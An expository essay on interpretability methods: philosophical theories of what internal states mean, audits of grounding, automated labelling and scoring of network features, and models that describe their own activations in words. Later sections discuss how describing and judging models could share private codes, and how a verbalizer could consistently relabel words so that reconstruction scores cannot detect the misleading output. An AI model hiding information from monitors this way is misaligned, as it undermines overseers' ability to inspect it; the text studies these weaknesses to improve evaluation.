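To see how this could help with a network, imagine a robot lawnmower with two internal states, A and B. In every garden it has visited, the dogs were on the lawn, so both states were active in the same places. We can't tell from their activity alone which is about dogs and which is about grass. But A makes the robot steer around something, while B makes it lower its blades. If A is about dogs and B is about grass, the robot avoids dogs and mows lawns. That makes much more sense for a lawnmower than the reverse interpretation, in which it steers around lawns and lowers its blades for dogs.

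Chalmers explains that most theories of mental content appeal to what a state carries information about, to how the system uses it, or to both. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use work better for abstract concepts but often leave several interpretations open. Even in the example, A might be about dogs or about anything a lawnmower should avoid. Researchers combine the two kinds of evidence when they train a probe and then change the state to see how the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT.

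Lewis thought nobody could carry out his project with a real person, because nobody knows enough about a person's brain. Chalmers thinks the prospects are better with AI systems, since researchers can know a network's structure, weights and activations almost completely. He proposes building a "thought logging" system that keeps a running record of what a model believes and wants. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and 80% confidence that a particular queen move will achieve it. Some of a system's thoughts may not be expressible in any human language, so Chalmers suggests that recording them may require new notation.

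The interpreter's own concepts are still the standard, though. To treat the robot as mostly right about its surroundings, she has to decide what is in them. If she mistakes a fox for a dog, and the robot avoids the fox, she will record a correct belief about a dog. But her mistake is easier to detect than a wrong label in an ordinary test. The label has to fit only one classification, whereas her interpretation also has to fit the robot's other states and its actions. If the robot avoids foxes but ignores dogs everywhere else, her record of this encounter will look odd.

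The facts inside a system may also be insufficient to determine what it is thinking about. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. A person there could be in the same internal state as someone on Earth yet be thinking about the other liquid. Chalmers proposes either adding facts about the environment to the interpreter's evidence or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". Adding those facts requires somebody to classify the liquid first, and the sceptic can ask the same question about that classification. The description may be enough to predict what the system will do, but it doesn't determine which liquid the system is thinking about.

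### Taking a person's concepts as the standard

Researchers can also accept the sceptic's conclusion and deny that it matters. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) takes a position close to this. It holds that the purpose of naming a machine's concepts is to let the machine communicate with a particular person. An explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which would be gibberish to a patient. If the purpose is communication, the researcher wants the machine's classification to match the person's.

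Marconato and colleagues distinguish the factors that produce an image from the concepts a person uses to describe it. A colour-blind person may be unable to tell apart two wavelengths of light that both affect a photograph. Someone who calls an apple red and ripe probably knows little about the biological processes that made it look that way. The machine should match the person's concepts, which the researchers call "understandable by definition", even where they differ from the factors that produced the image.

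To explain what a match requires, they imagine giving the person a set of knobs, each of which changes one of her own concepts in a picture, while a display shows the machine's internal variables. If turning the "size" knob moves one variable in a way she can follow, she can call that variable "size". In symbols, each of the machine's variables should have the form

*m* = μ(*h*, *n*),

where *h* is the value of a single human concept, *n* is random noise and μ is a function that meets two conditions.

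- The variable depends on no other concept. If it also changes when she turns the "colour" knob, she won't know which name to give it.
- On average, the variable always rises or always falls as she turns the knob in one direction.

The second condition is needed because a variable can depend only on size and still be confusing. If the knob has five settings, a variable that takes the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 is easy to name. One that takes the values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 contains the same information about size, but she couldn't guess what a rise from 3 to 4 means.

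Matching a person's concept is a sensible goal for explanations, but it doesn't address the sceptic's question. If a self-driving car's network learned its concept of a red light from a colour-blind person who confuses some red and green lamps, it could match that person's concept perfectly and still drive through a red light. The standard also varies from person to person, so "dog" may be the right name for a feature for one user but not for another.

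Choosing a standard also doesn't make it easy to test for a match. Real photographs have no setting that changes only whether a dog is present, so someone has to find or make pairs of pictures that differ in that but in nothing else that matters.

Kim and colleagues describe a test in which a person studies a machine's concept and then predicts how the machine will classify new examples. The machine's classification, rather than the person's, counts as correct, so nobody has to decide beforehand what the concept means or whether it has a human equivalent. If the machine's classification isn't available, they suggest measuring whether the person has improved at a task, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating has gone up. Using the machine's classification as the standard avoids part of the circle, because a researcher can read off whether a feature is active. But the test shows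 only that the person can predict the machine on examples like those tested. If every dog in those examples is standing on grass, a person who thinks the concept is "dog" could predict correctly even if the machine is detecting grass.

### An audit that declares its standard

In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (December 2025, revised October 2026), Quigley and Maynard accept that every test needs a standard and require the tester to state it. They treat grounding as a matter of degree, and the tester measures that degree with an audit.

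Before the audit, the tester declares what each symbol should mean, which cases the test covers, how to measure the distance between two meanings, and how large an error is acceptable. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to pick up the red mug left of the bowl. The tester might declare that the command refers to a certain mug in this kitchen, that the other test cases will come from kitchens the robot has never been in, and that the robot should cope with typing errors and changes in lighting.

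Quigley and Maynard tried the audit on a small network that learned to follow commands on a 10-by-10 map. They declared that RED means the point (8, 8), BLUE means (2, 2), and each of the four compass directions means a step of length 1. The meaning of a two-word command is the sum of its two words' meanings, so RED WEST means (7, 8). The network learned the single words and six of the eight two-word commands by trial and error. Training left out RED WEST and BLUE EAST. A command succeeded if the network ended within 0.5 of the target.

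| Question in the audit | Result for the network |
|---|---|
| Do the mechanisms belong to the system, and did it acquire them itself? | Yes, through training |
| Do single words have their intended meanings? | Largest error 0.098 |
| Do whole commands have their intended meanings? | Largest error 0.580; 7 of 8 commands succeed |
| Does combining the two words contribute to success? | Yes; without it, no command succeeds |
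| Did training keep this mechanism because it led to success? | Unknown |
| How far can a disturbance of size 0.5 in the internal state move the result? | Up to 0.840 |
| Is each command the sum of its parts? | Within 0.062 for practised commands, but off by 0.670 for RED WEST |

The failure of RED WEST shows why the audit has separate questions. The network placed RED at (8.034, 7.955) and WEST at (−1.077, −0.062), both nearly correct. Their sum is (6.957, 7.893), which is 0.115 from the target. But the network's answer to RED WEST was (7.518, 8.260), which is 0.580 away and counts as a failure. The network had good meanings for both words but didn't combine them correctly. Neither an overall success rate of 87.5% nor a test of the single words would have revealed this.

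A second version of the network learned from the correct coordinates instead of by trial and error. It succeeded on both commands it hadn't practised, but its answers still differed from the sum of the parts by as much as 0.458. Its better answers therefore didn't mean it had learned to combine words by addition.

The result for disturbances also shows that testing only random cases can miss the largest effects. When Quigley and Maynard disturbed the network's internal state in 256 random directions, the answer moved by 0.095 on average. In the worst direction it moved by 0.840, almost nine times as far.

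Like the selection-based theory of reference, the audit concerns history, which experiments on the finished network alone can't settle. Quigley and Maynard suggest retraining the network with rewards that ignore the direction words. They didn't run this experiment, so they recorded the history as uncertified.

Because the tester has declared every choice, other people can see how much the result depends on each one. With a tolerance of 0.6 instead of 0.5, all eight commands succeed. With a tolerance of 0.1, both unpractised commands fail. The choice of standard can matter as much. Quigley and Maynard also audited the word embeddings of an older system, word2vec, against human ratings of how related two words are and separate ratings of how similar their meanings are. "Coffee" and "cup", for example, are closely related but don't mean similar things. With a tolerance of 0.20, 77.9% of words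 passed on relatedness and 54.9% of words in the same embeddings passed on similarity.

The audit doesn't answer the sceptic's main objection, because it takes the intended meanings from the tester. This does no harm on the map, where Quigley and Maynard can't be wrong that RED means (8, 8) because they chose that meaning. But a tester can be wrong about which animals are horses. If a tester believes that the cows in dark photographs are horses and uses this as the standard, a network with the same misconception will score well and a more accurate network will score worse.

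Quigley and Maynard acknowledge that the audit can't resolve such disputes. Declaring a standard lets others inspect and challenge it, but showing that it is right requires separate arguments. The audit also leaves open whether a system's states have meaning of their own or only the meaning the tester gives them.

They do suggest, citing Chang's book, that the audit itself can be checked by comparing its results with two reference cases, ordinary human speech and a formal language whose meanings are exact by construction. If competent speakers kept failing under a well-supported standard, this would count against the audit, much as an unsteady reading in boiling water counted against either the thermometer or the fixed point. They haven't yet measured human speech this way.

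## When language models label and score the features of other models

Templeton's team found 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 65 years, so researchers have language models describe features and grade the descriptions. A description can get a high grade because the grading model shares the mistakes of the model that wrote it, which makes the grading circular. Ordinary faults in the test can also produce high grades, and they account for most of the documented failures.

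### From activations to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht explain the steps in *Automated Interpretability* (2024).

1. Run the small model on 50,000 texts and record how active the unit is at each token.
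2. Show GPT-4 the 20 texts that activated the unit most, along with the activity at each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 only this description and some texts, and ask it to predict the unit's activity at each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activity.

The score is usually the correlation between the two,

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) ÷ √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²],

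where *a* is the real activity at a token, *p* is the prediction, *ā* and *p̄* are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens. Suppose a unit's activity on "The dog barked again" is 0, 8, 4 and 0. A judge model that has only the description "dogs" might predict 0, 8, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.87. Predicting 4 for "dog" instead of 8 would give the same result, because correlation ignores scale.

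OpenAI's announcement reports descriptions for all 307,200 units. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. It also warns that even a high-scoring description might fail on unusual texts, because it is "simply describing a correlation". In a stricter test, Bills and colleagues replaced the unit's activity with the predicted values and measured how much GPT-2's output changed. This test took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

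Predicting a number for every token is expensive too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge decides whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, the text has marks on some of its tokens, and the judge decides whether they are on the right ones. A description that gets the word right but misses the context it must appear in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. One common score for such tests is

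balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples judged active + share of inactive examples judged inactive).

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

### Where the procedure is circular

This procedure has an advantage over asking a second model whether a description sounds right. The network computes the activations independently of the judge, so the judge can't raise the score just by approving of the description. If the description is "dogs" but the feature responds only to foxes, predictions of activity on texts about dogs will be wrong.

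Scoring becomes circular when the model that writes a description and the model that judges it misread the examples, or the description itself, in the same way. Chiaburu and colleagues described features of image models by giving a language model captions of small parts of pictures, each with the feature's activity. For one feature, a caption about a grassy field came with an activity of 5 and one about a cloudy sky with an activity of 6. The same model, Gemma 4 12B, wrote the descriptions and predicted the activity. If the captions had called artificial turf "grass", Gemma could have used the word in its description and then made good predictions from captions with the same mistake, which a person looking at the pictures would have noticed.

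A description could also work as a private code that GPT-4 can interpret but people can't, as "lack" did for Gemma. Bills and colleagues tested for this by checking that people also preferred the high-scoring descriptions. Another precaution is to have different models write and judge the descriptions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each wrote descriptions and tested the other's. This removes codes that work for only one of the models, but not mistakes that both learned from similar text.

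The remaining failures in this section would mislead even if the judge were a careful person who had never met the writer.

### Descriptions that are too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active for the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet".

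| Description | Share of active pictures that fit the description | Share of fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" fits as well as "pet" if we look only at the pictures that activate the unit, and so does "dog" if we look only at pictures of dogs. The overlap, which Network Dissection also used, is the only measure in the table that identifies "pet" as the right description.

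Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the scores. The missing-labels test starts with the correct labels for a concept and deletes half of the positive ones at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds wrong positive labels at random until there are twice as many positive labels, as if the description were too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 measures reliably did: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of real units in the extra-labels test.

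The reason is that most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 texts, and a description fits those 100 and another 100 in which the feature is inactive. The description is wrong half the time it applies. But it is right about all the active texts and 9,800 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0.99) = 0.995. Its F1 score is only 0.67. Testing on 50 active and 50 random inactive texts, as many researchers do, has the same weakness. The description wrongly fits only about 1% of the inactive texts, so about 60% of random samples of 50 would contain none of them.

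Correlation also becomes less reliable at detecting extra labels when researchers choose the texts in this way. Bills and colleagues often scored descriptions on a mixture of highly activating and random texts, because random texts alone contain so little activity. With such a mixture, correlation fell noticeably in only 60% of the extra-labels tests on real units, compared with almost 100% on ordinary samples. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the GPT-4 descriptions with the most confident scores.

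Newer papers report the same problem. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined features related to the letters in tokens. On a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the description "contains the letter" scored 0.78, while the letter concept the researchers started from scored 0.56. They attribute the gap to the sample, which doesn't penalise broad descriptions, and recommend scoring on the whole vocabulary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports that broad descriptions can score well even when inaccurate.

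None of this is circular. Oikarinen and colleagues used correct labels, so a better judge would have produced the same misleading scores.

### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

Even an accurate description of a feature may not describe anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both, then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each autoencoder and to run the fuzzing test on the descriptions.

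In the larger models, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the scores fell almost to chance, so the pipeline did not give high scores to everything.

A random network still processes the same word in much the same way each time, so a feature in it can respond to one particular word, and "the word 'dog'" may be an accurate description of that feature. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The fuzzing score did not reflect this difference because it measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity, not whether training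 produced the feature. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders find the right features when researchers know what these are. They made artificial activations, each with 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. Then they trained four designs of autoencoder, each of which could learn 3,200 directions and use about 20 at a time. A common measure of success is

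explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all very common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions. The artificial directions had no meanings, so this experiment tested reconstruction, not descriptions.

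Korznikov and colleagues tested feature descriptions using activations from a real model, Gemma 2 2B. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained ordinary autoencoders and versions in which one of these parts stayed random or nearly so. GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each autoencoder, and a separate copy used each description to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. The best version with a random part scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. Versions with a random part also scored close to ordinary autoencoders at isolating a given concept in a single feature (0.69 compared with 0.72) and at changing one fact about a city without disturbing others (0.73 compared with 0.72).

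The 0.87 is less damaging than it first appears. It comes from a version whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, each direction could still have a learned component of up to 0.6. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active, which is all that the descriptions are used to predict. When the encoder stayed random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The interpretability scores also come from a single run. The experiment does show that a high score is poor evidence that the network uses a feature's *direction*. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

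### A rule that ignores the description

For a high score to be evidence for a description, it should be hard to get without the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features, and found that high scores can be easy to get that way. A typical test has 20 short texts that activate the feature and five that don't.

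The program that builds the tests marks tokens in both active and inactive texts. In an active text, it marks each token where the activity is at least 30% of its peak. An inactive text has no activity, so the program marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the active texts, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 30% threshold, so inactive texts get more marks than active ones, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9.

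Chen's rule labels a text "no" if it has the number of marks that inactive texts get, and "yes" otherwise. Over 1,001 tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions. In one test, every active text had one mark and every inactive text had two, so counting the marks gave the right answer all 25 times.

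The comparison is a little unfair because Chen gave the rule the number of marks in the inactive texts. A rule that estimates that number from the largest number of marks in the test scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the judges. The result was inconclusive on a much smaller set of tests from a Gemma model. Chen also had to reconstruct the marks because the website stores only the judges' answers.

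Judges may not have used the shortcut of counting marks, either. Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks in active and inactive texts followed the same pattern. Counting then scored 0.499, no better than chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so Llama had evidently not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active text if the text's central token was unmarked. Most active texts have their peak at that token, so Gemini may have learned to expect a mark there. Alternatively, active texts without a mark there may simply be harder to judge.

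Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts had made published rankings of features wrong. But the test was not very sensitive, since in all 200 trials it missed a shortcut that Chen had planted.

In OpenAI's data for 400 units of GPT-2 XL, the average correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the real activity was 0.160. The files list the five most activating texts first, and predicting 1 for every token in those texts and 0 for all others gives a correlation of 0.227. GPT-4's descriptions and predictions together therefore carried less information about the activity than the order of the texts, which GPT-4 was not shown.

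### Would the same feature get the same score twice?

Regnault compared thermometers that differed only in ways that shouldn't matter, and researchers can test scores in the same way. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one setting at a time. They measured consistency as

reliability = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within the same feature).

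A reliability of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score. A reliability of 0 means that a feature's score one time does not help predict its score the next, and slightly negative estimates mean about the same. Each cell of the table gives the figure for Pythia-160M first, then the figure for Apertus-8B, a larger language model.

| What changed | Predicting activity at each token | Detection | Fuzzing |
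|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Some variation in scores between collections of text is legitimate, because a feature for programming terms may not activate on Wikipedia. But scores also changed substantially between two collections of general web text. Variation from the random choice of examples has no similar justification, yet it accounted for 59% of the variance in the token-by-token scores on Pythia, while differences between autoencoder designs accounted for less than 7%. On most measures, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing scores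 changed even when the description was only rephrased.

The third row also bears on circularity. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout, and van der Ben and colleagues compared descriptions it had written with descriptions by GPT-4o mini. If high detection scores came mainly from a private code that Gemini used both to write and to judge descriptions, the scores should have changed a lot when the writer changed. They stayed fairly consistent, which suggests that such a code was not the main source of high scores, at least in detection.

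A clear feature may score low because its description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore adapted existing tests to work without descriptions. The resulting scores can help compare autoencoders, but they can't show whether a feature's description is correct.

Averages over many features are much steadier than scores for single features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the automated description test five times on one autoencoder with different random choices. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Chanin calculated that the scores of two single runs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. This is precise enough to compare very different autoencoders, but researchers usually compare similar ones. When Chanin trained four variants of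 one design three times each, the differences between training runs and between stages of training were large enough to hide any differences between the variants. Two other measures in the same benchmark had a worse fault, because at some settings their scores fell as training went on, which favored less-trained autoencoders.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a hundred probes could give consistent results because they all detect grass instead of the intended concept. Chanin checked some measures against artificial features whose true directions were known, but could not check the description test this way because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

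### What a score has to beat

Chen proposes a minimum standard. Let *S* be the best score that any rule in a list fixed beforehand can get on the same test without using the description. A judge's score counts as evidence about the description only if

score with the real description > *S* and score with a shuffled description ≤ *S*,

where a shuffled description is one that belongs to a different feature. The first condition rules out scores that the construction of the test could explain. The second makes sure that the judge's success depends on having the right description and not on a talent for guessing which tokens are usually active.

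Scores can meet this standard. Chen cut ordinary web text at random places so that a token's position gave no information about a feature's activity. Across 49 features, predictions by Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity, compared with 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, scored 0.194 with the correct descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Rules based on position scored close to zero. The strongest baseline used the true average activity of each piece of text, which no judge would know, and scored 0.166. Jev's lead over this baseline was no longer statistically significant after Chen corrected for multiple comparisons.

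The baseline depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A researcher who claims that training produced a feature has to show that it scores higher than features from a randomised copy of the network. Even then, a measure such as the range of tokens the feature responds to may be more informative than the score. If the claim is that one autoencoder is better than another, the difference in their scores has to be larger than the variation from repeating the training and the test.

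A feature's description has to score higher than its closest alternatives to show that the name is right. If a feature responds to grass and most texts about dogs also mention grass, "dogs" will easily score higher than a shuffled description such as "tax law". It should also be compared with "grass", on texts that mention only one of the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to this test by including texts in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. These texts are harder than random ones to distinguish from texts that activate the feature, but they help only if some feature captures the relevant difference.

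Researchers can also write new texts to fit the description and see whether the feature activates. This reduces the circularity, because the result depends on the network being studied. The test is one of four measures in *FADE* (2025), which warns that a single measure can mislead. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains the other three. Two compare a judge's ratings of existing texts with the feature's activity, and one tests whether steering the feature makes the model produce text that fits the description.

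*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of published names that failed such a test. Neuronpedia described one feature as concerning instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The feature responded to a narrower subject, the programming language Dart. A baseline description of another feature was "third-person singular verbs", but that feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

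Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests with generated examples favour descriptions that are too narrow. Texts with "Hates" in a film title would activate the second feature even if it also responded to "Loves" in film titles. Detecting the response to "Loves" requires testing titles that the description doesn't cover.

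## When a model describes its own internal states in words

Language models that name features usually receive only the texts on which a feature is active. Researchers can also put an activation itself into a language model and have the model describe what the activation contains. This is called activation verbalization. The describing model, or verbalizer, is often a copy of the model that produced the activation (the target model), because a copy already computes with the same kind of activations.

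### Putting an activation into a prompt

A language model represents each token of its prompt as a list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. A researcher can overwrite the activation at one position. For example, she might run the target model on "the United States" and record the activation at the last token. She then gives the verbalizer the prompt "The currency of x is" and replaces the verbalizer's activation at the placeholder x with the recorded one. If the verbalizer continues with "the dollar", the recorded activation seems to contain information about the United States.

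Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, works this way and needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. In LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, the verbalizer is first trained on questions about activations, using answers the researchers already know. For example, they instruct the target to talk like a pirate, record its activations during a conversation, and train the verbalizer to answer questions about the target's tone from those activations.

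Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Their verbalizers, called activation oracles, also learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive, and to predict the words just before or after the activation. Instead of overwriting the placeholder's numbers *h*, they add the recorded activation *v* after scaling it to the same length:

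*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* ÷ ‖*v*‖

The scaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, whose lengths can differ.

### Information that isn't in the input

A verbalizer that answers "the dollar" may have recovered only the words "United States" from the activation and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. In that case the researcher has learned nothing new about the target, because she chose the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using six kinds of facts from earlier studies, including countries' currencies and athletes' sports. They used the same model as target and verbalizer. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activations.

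| Method | What the answering model received | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA training | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of the last token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| No verbalization | Input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the plain text on average. The trained verbalizer may still have used information in the activations besides the input, but these tasks can't show whether it did.

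Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and had ordinary Llama 3 answer the questions from the rebuilt text. It again averaged 0.64. The input text recoverable from the activations is therefore enough to explain the trained verbalizer's score. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and gives it as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

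A better test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game, and trained the target on biographies and interviews about them. In one version the attributes were typical for the person's name. In another the researchers shuffled them among the people, and in a third both the names and the attributes were made up. The table shows averages over the six attributes for Llama 3.

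| Attributes | Input text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When names no longer gave clues to the facts, the trained verbalizer almost always failed, although the target had learned the facts. Given activations from the target with shuffled facts, the verbalizer gave answers that matched the typical attributes better than the attributes the target had learned, so it was probably guessing from the names. Patchscopes' score of 0.12 may be mostly due to chance, because it produces one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and is counted as correct if any of them is right. A chance match is more likely when the number of possible answers is limited, as it is for sports.

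The researchers also taught the verbalizer about a larger set of made-up people. After LatentQA training, its average score was 0.24 when the target had learned the same facts and 0.27 when the target had never encountered them. The target's knowledge made no visible difference to the score, though both scores are partly luck because each question had at most ten possible answers.

Karvonen and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They used 20 models, each trained by other researchers to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The prompts didn't contain the word, and the oracle was a version of the original model from before this training, so it couldn't have got the word from the input or from having learned the secret itself. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Verbalization can therefore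 convey information that isn't in the input, though here it usually failed. More varied training data usually improved the oracles, which may partly explain why they did better than the verbalizers in Li's experiments.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

LatentQA requires questions with known answers, which researchers seldom have for what they most want to learn about a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by testing whether a second model can rebuild an activation from the first model's description of it.

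1. The target model processes a text, and the researchers record the activation *h* at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target, receives *h* in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that ends at the layer *h* came from, receives only these paragraphs and outputs an estimate *ĥ*.
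4. Training changes both copies to reduce the loss, which is the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the activation and the estimate.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with each update moving its estimate towards *h*. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, because it samples its words at random and a sampled word can't be adjusted by a small amount. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better estimates more likely.

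The researchers measure success by explained variance, which is also used to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

### What keeps the text readable

The loss doesn't require the description to be in English or to relate to the text that produced the activation. If the verbalizer wrote "bagh kel" for every activation about dogs and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase back into such an activation, the loss would be just as low. When the researchers began with plain copies of the target, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the explained variance rose.

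They prevent this in two ways. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes, for each of hundreds of thousands of text snippets, what a language model would be "thinking about" when predicting the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This step alone gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty grows as the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word move away from those it had after learning from the summaries.

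English words could still have the wrong meanings. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. Every reconstruction would stay the same, but the swapped words would mislead a person each time. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can detect such a consistent relabelling. The proof resembles Putnam's argument about cats and cherries, with the reconstruction score in place of truth.

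Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The explained variance fell only slightly, so the reconstructor evidently relies mostly on ordinary meanings. Denamganaï gave the descriptions to reconstructors from other autoencoders and found signs of a private convention in one of two autoencoders.

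However, a description can use words with their ordinary meanings and still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B that started from deliberately false summaries. It reached an explained variance of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from normal summaries. At the end of training, a judge model rated 0.7% of its claims about the text as plausible, compared with only 7.6% for the one that started from normal summaries. Its explained variance may have been high partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder that learned only from the final paragraph of each summary, which concerns that last word, reached 0.67.

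### Identifying a state without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from its description shows only that the description identifies the activation. They imagine a description whose first part lists words that activate the state, such as "unfortunately" and "sorry", and whose second part explains that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right activation. Deleting the second part, which describes what the state does, would then leave the reconstruction score unchanged.

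If the second part does affect the reconstruction, the score still doesn't test whether that part is true. If someone replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only by as much as the new words moved the reconstruction towards the activation or away from it. A false claim scores as well as a true one if its wording produces the same reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out, but the description doesn't establish what he did that night.

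In Šekrst and Geld's second example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin. They acknowledge that the two phrases would not lead to identical reconstructions in practice, but a reconstructor that recovered only the reference to Texas would score them equally.

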